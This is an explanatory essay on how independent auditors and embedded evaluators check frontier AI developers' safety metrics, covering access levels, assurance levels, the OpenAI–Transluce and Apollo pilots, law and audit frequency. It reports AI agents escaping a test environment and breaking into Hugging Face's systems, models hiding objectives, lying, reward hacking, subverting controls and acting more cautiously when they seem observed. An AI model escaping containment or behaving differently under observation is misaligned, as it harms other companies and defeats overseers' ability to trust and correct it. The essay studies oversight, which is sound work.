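Someone auditing a metric is mainly interested in the third row but usually needs the others too. To check a grader that counts deceptive answers, for example, the auditor has to read a random sample of the transcripts it graded, and may have to ask an engineer why some are missing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters most. In an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argued that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

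Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access. Even ordinary query access can help someone copy a model, extract its training data or get around its safeguards, and deeper access exposes trade secrets and users' private information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for them. But if the company's own model writes the summary, the auditors are again relying on the company's account.

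### What access, data and computing power each buy

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit, each using a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They trained the probe to answer the audit's question from the information they gave it, and varied how deep its access to the model went, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

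A model passes each input through a series of layers before it produces an answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. Higher levels added the scores behind the answer, then the activity in the last layer, then the activity in each earlier layer, back to the first.

The first audit measured how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and found that the number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than the auditor's level of access. The number of queries should matter, because the audit estimates a difference between two averages. Suppose an auditor sends 100 loan applications, half from each group, to a model that approves about half of them. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 10,000 applications it falls to 1 point, whether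 or not the auditor can see inside the model.

In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input. A lender could do this to hide discrimination. Detecting it depended on access to the model's internal layers. The early layers helped most, presumably because they most clearly reflect the input the model actually processed.

The third audit was an attempt to detect lies told by four large language models. Only access to the last layer was crucial, while more queries and a bigger probe helped modestly. For kinds of lie that the probe hadn't been trained on, extra access didn't always help, but a bigger probe did.

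Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company that won't open its model to auditors could sometimes offer them more queries instead. This would suit a fairness audit much better than one looking for manipulation. The exact rates of exchange between queries and internal access won't carry over to real audits, because the researchers knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, while a real auditor has no list of the lies a company's newest model has told. A developer willing to replace a model's answers might also falsify its internal readings, so an auditor who suspects this needs to run the model independently.

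Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

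| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasibility and use, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about one system | The best of current practice, and the suggested minimum for leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements, across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
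| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe confidence in the audit, not how safe the company is. A developer with a clean AAL-1 report might be more dangerous than one with a damning AAL-2 report, because a clean AAL-1 report means roughly that the auditor found no serious problem in what the company showed.

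An investigation at OpenAI shows how much outsiders may have to take on trust. In 2026, some of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigators were three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They could investigate seven questions agreed in advance, but they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

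### The first embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar.

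Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Supporters of auditing often give the same reason.

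OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment tests.

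Transluce's project with OpenAI is almost purely an audit of internal metrics. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The team can read the tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the models' raw reasoning. It can also check OpenAI's results by running some of its own tests on several models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released.

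Transluce decides the conclusions of its report, but OpenAI has much control over what goes into it. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about the unreleased models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on newer ones, the committee would find out, but the public wouldn't. Transluce will at least list the requests OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions.

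Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. That is about 520 days of work, nearly 30 times as much as the Hugging Face investigation took, and the project covers only one type of risk. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

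NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. In Apollo's project, employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can't talk substantively with the evaluators until OpenAI knows about it. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

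How freely staff can talk to evaluators was already a sensitive subject. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026. OpenAI says they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute that account, and one reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled.

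### Payment and independence

Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, which pays only for computing power, equipment and desk space. This removes the financial pressure, but an evaluator can face similar pressure when its next project depends on the company's goodwill, because a harsh report could lose it access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and haven't settled the details.

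More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for three financial safeguards. AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Goodfire fits the second condition poorly, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which may be a sign of independence.

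Brundage and colleagues add safeguards against more gradual influence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

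Their only recommendation on payment is urgent work on alternatives to having the auditee pay. Audits that companies don't pay for need donors, who may not want to support large teams at six companies indefinitely. A common fund that companies pay into, with someone else assigning the auditors, would deal with both problems, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence for this. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for textile factories because so few organisations can do the work, but a regulator, rather than the company, could still choose the auditor.

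### What companies have promised and what the law requires

An auditor can check a claim only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion for internal audit. The median for governance, which includes auditing and board oversight, was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

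These scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. They also predate the promises of autumn 2026. The frameworks' vagueness is the more lasting problem for an auditor. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, a commitment a company would keep even if it never considered the step.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

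*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no agreed date for completing an audit.

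Checking whether controls work goes further than checking whether they exist, but auditors could do it in two very different ways. Suppose a company has software that watches its AI agents for sabotage. One auditor could stage 100 harmless sabotage attempts and count how many the software catches. Another could confirm that the software is switched on and that someone reads its alerts. If the software missed half the attempts, only the first auditor would find out. Which approach auditors take may depend on the companies' control standards, which are due a month after the auditors start.

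Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules favouring accredited firms.

The European Union has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, except in cases such as when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or when the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. These tests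 provide a new measurement of the model, but they may not audit the company's metrics, because the evaluators could report their results without comparing them with the company's own.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. They have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It also defines a reportable incident so narrowly that, according to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

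A New York City law comes closer to verifying a number. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly audit, in which an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. But the law covers employers' use of the tools and does not address the dangers that the state laws do.

### How often to audit

Companies normally have their accounts audited once a year, but a lot can change at an AI developer in that time. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, reports that the time horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold between quarterly audits, about threefold between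 half-yearly audits and tenfold between yearly audits. It would slightly more than double during Apollo's four months at OpenAI.

Auditors can't work out the right interval between audits from this figure alone. The time horizon measures ability, and a tenfold increase doesn't make a company's safety tests ten times less accurate. Some tests may stay accurate through several generations of models, while others may fail the first time a model learns to recognise them. Auditors would need a record of past audits to base the interval on how often tests fail, and such a record hardly exists yet. For now, the speed of change is a reason to start with short intervals and lengthen them if the metrics stay accurate.

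Some auditors already work on a shorter schedule. Desai describes a new American scheme that combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Audits on fixed dates are easy to plan and hard for a company to postpone, but the company might replace an important model just after an audit.

Auditing every new model avoids that problem. Outside testers have often done this by examining the finished version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a model that works against its developers could do so during that time. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo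 would benefit from the embedded evaluation it recommends, but the order of events supports its argument. A company about to launch a model also has a strong commercial reason not to wait for testers.

The third option is continuous monitoring. For instance, software could send a sample of queries to a model every day and raise an alarm when the answers change. This is cheap and quick, but the monitor is itself a metric that can become less accurate over time, so people still have to check its results now and then against a fresh sample.

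Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. They also want each finding to lapse when the conditions behind it no longer hold. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a company's monitoring software catches 90% of sabotage attempts by a certain model, and in March the company replaces that model. The company could truthfully quote the 90% for the rest of the year, even though it was measured only on the old model. If the audit report had named the model as a condition, the finding would have expired in March.

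Audits, like nuclear inspections, cannot be frequent enough to stop harm that happens faster than people can respond. If an AI agent can break into another company's systems within hours, there is no time for an auditor to investigate and a board committee to meet. Only the company's own controls can stop such an agent, though auditors can test beforehand whether they would work.

### Disagreement about embedded evaluators

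Supporters of outside audits point out that most people affected by AI can't check what its developers tell them, and that other industries stopped trusting companies to assess themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make definite safety claims and that outsiders try to verify or refute them and publish the result. In its OpenAI project, Apollo will test four such claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their controls. This gives evaluators claims that they could find to be false, which most of the published frameworks don't do. The developer still has a say in which claims are tested.

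Some critics think auditors should not be embedded in the companies they audit. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find their new friends hard to criticise. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this capture has already happened, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Disclosing these ties counts in METR's favour but doesn't remove the problem.

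Gyges makes a stronger point about power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose. Doing so would attract a lot of attention, which gives some protection, but less than a law would.

There may also be too few people for the job. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. By that standard, a team of six can examine only a small part of a large developer. Desai worries that smaller firms may not be able to afford an audit.

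A narrow audit can mislead people even if every finding in it is correct. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a limited scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. An assessment of one training run or one set of tests could easily be misread this way, especially once companies can say they have an external auditor. Desai and Brundage's team both favour stating the scope and level of assurance prominently, though readers may still remember only that the company passed.

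Finally, embedded evaluators may see better behaviour from a model than other users do. Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models act somewhat differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI laboratories. An evaluator who works from an employee's account could therefore get those more cautious answers too. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use won't reveal a new problem before it happens. Sampling real use can show whether a company's test results are accurate today, but an auditor also needs deliberately difficult tests to find out what a model might do in situations that haven't come up yet.
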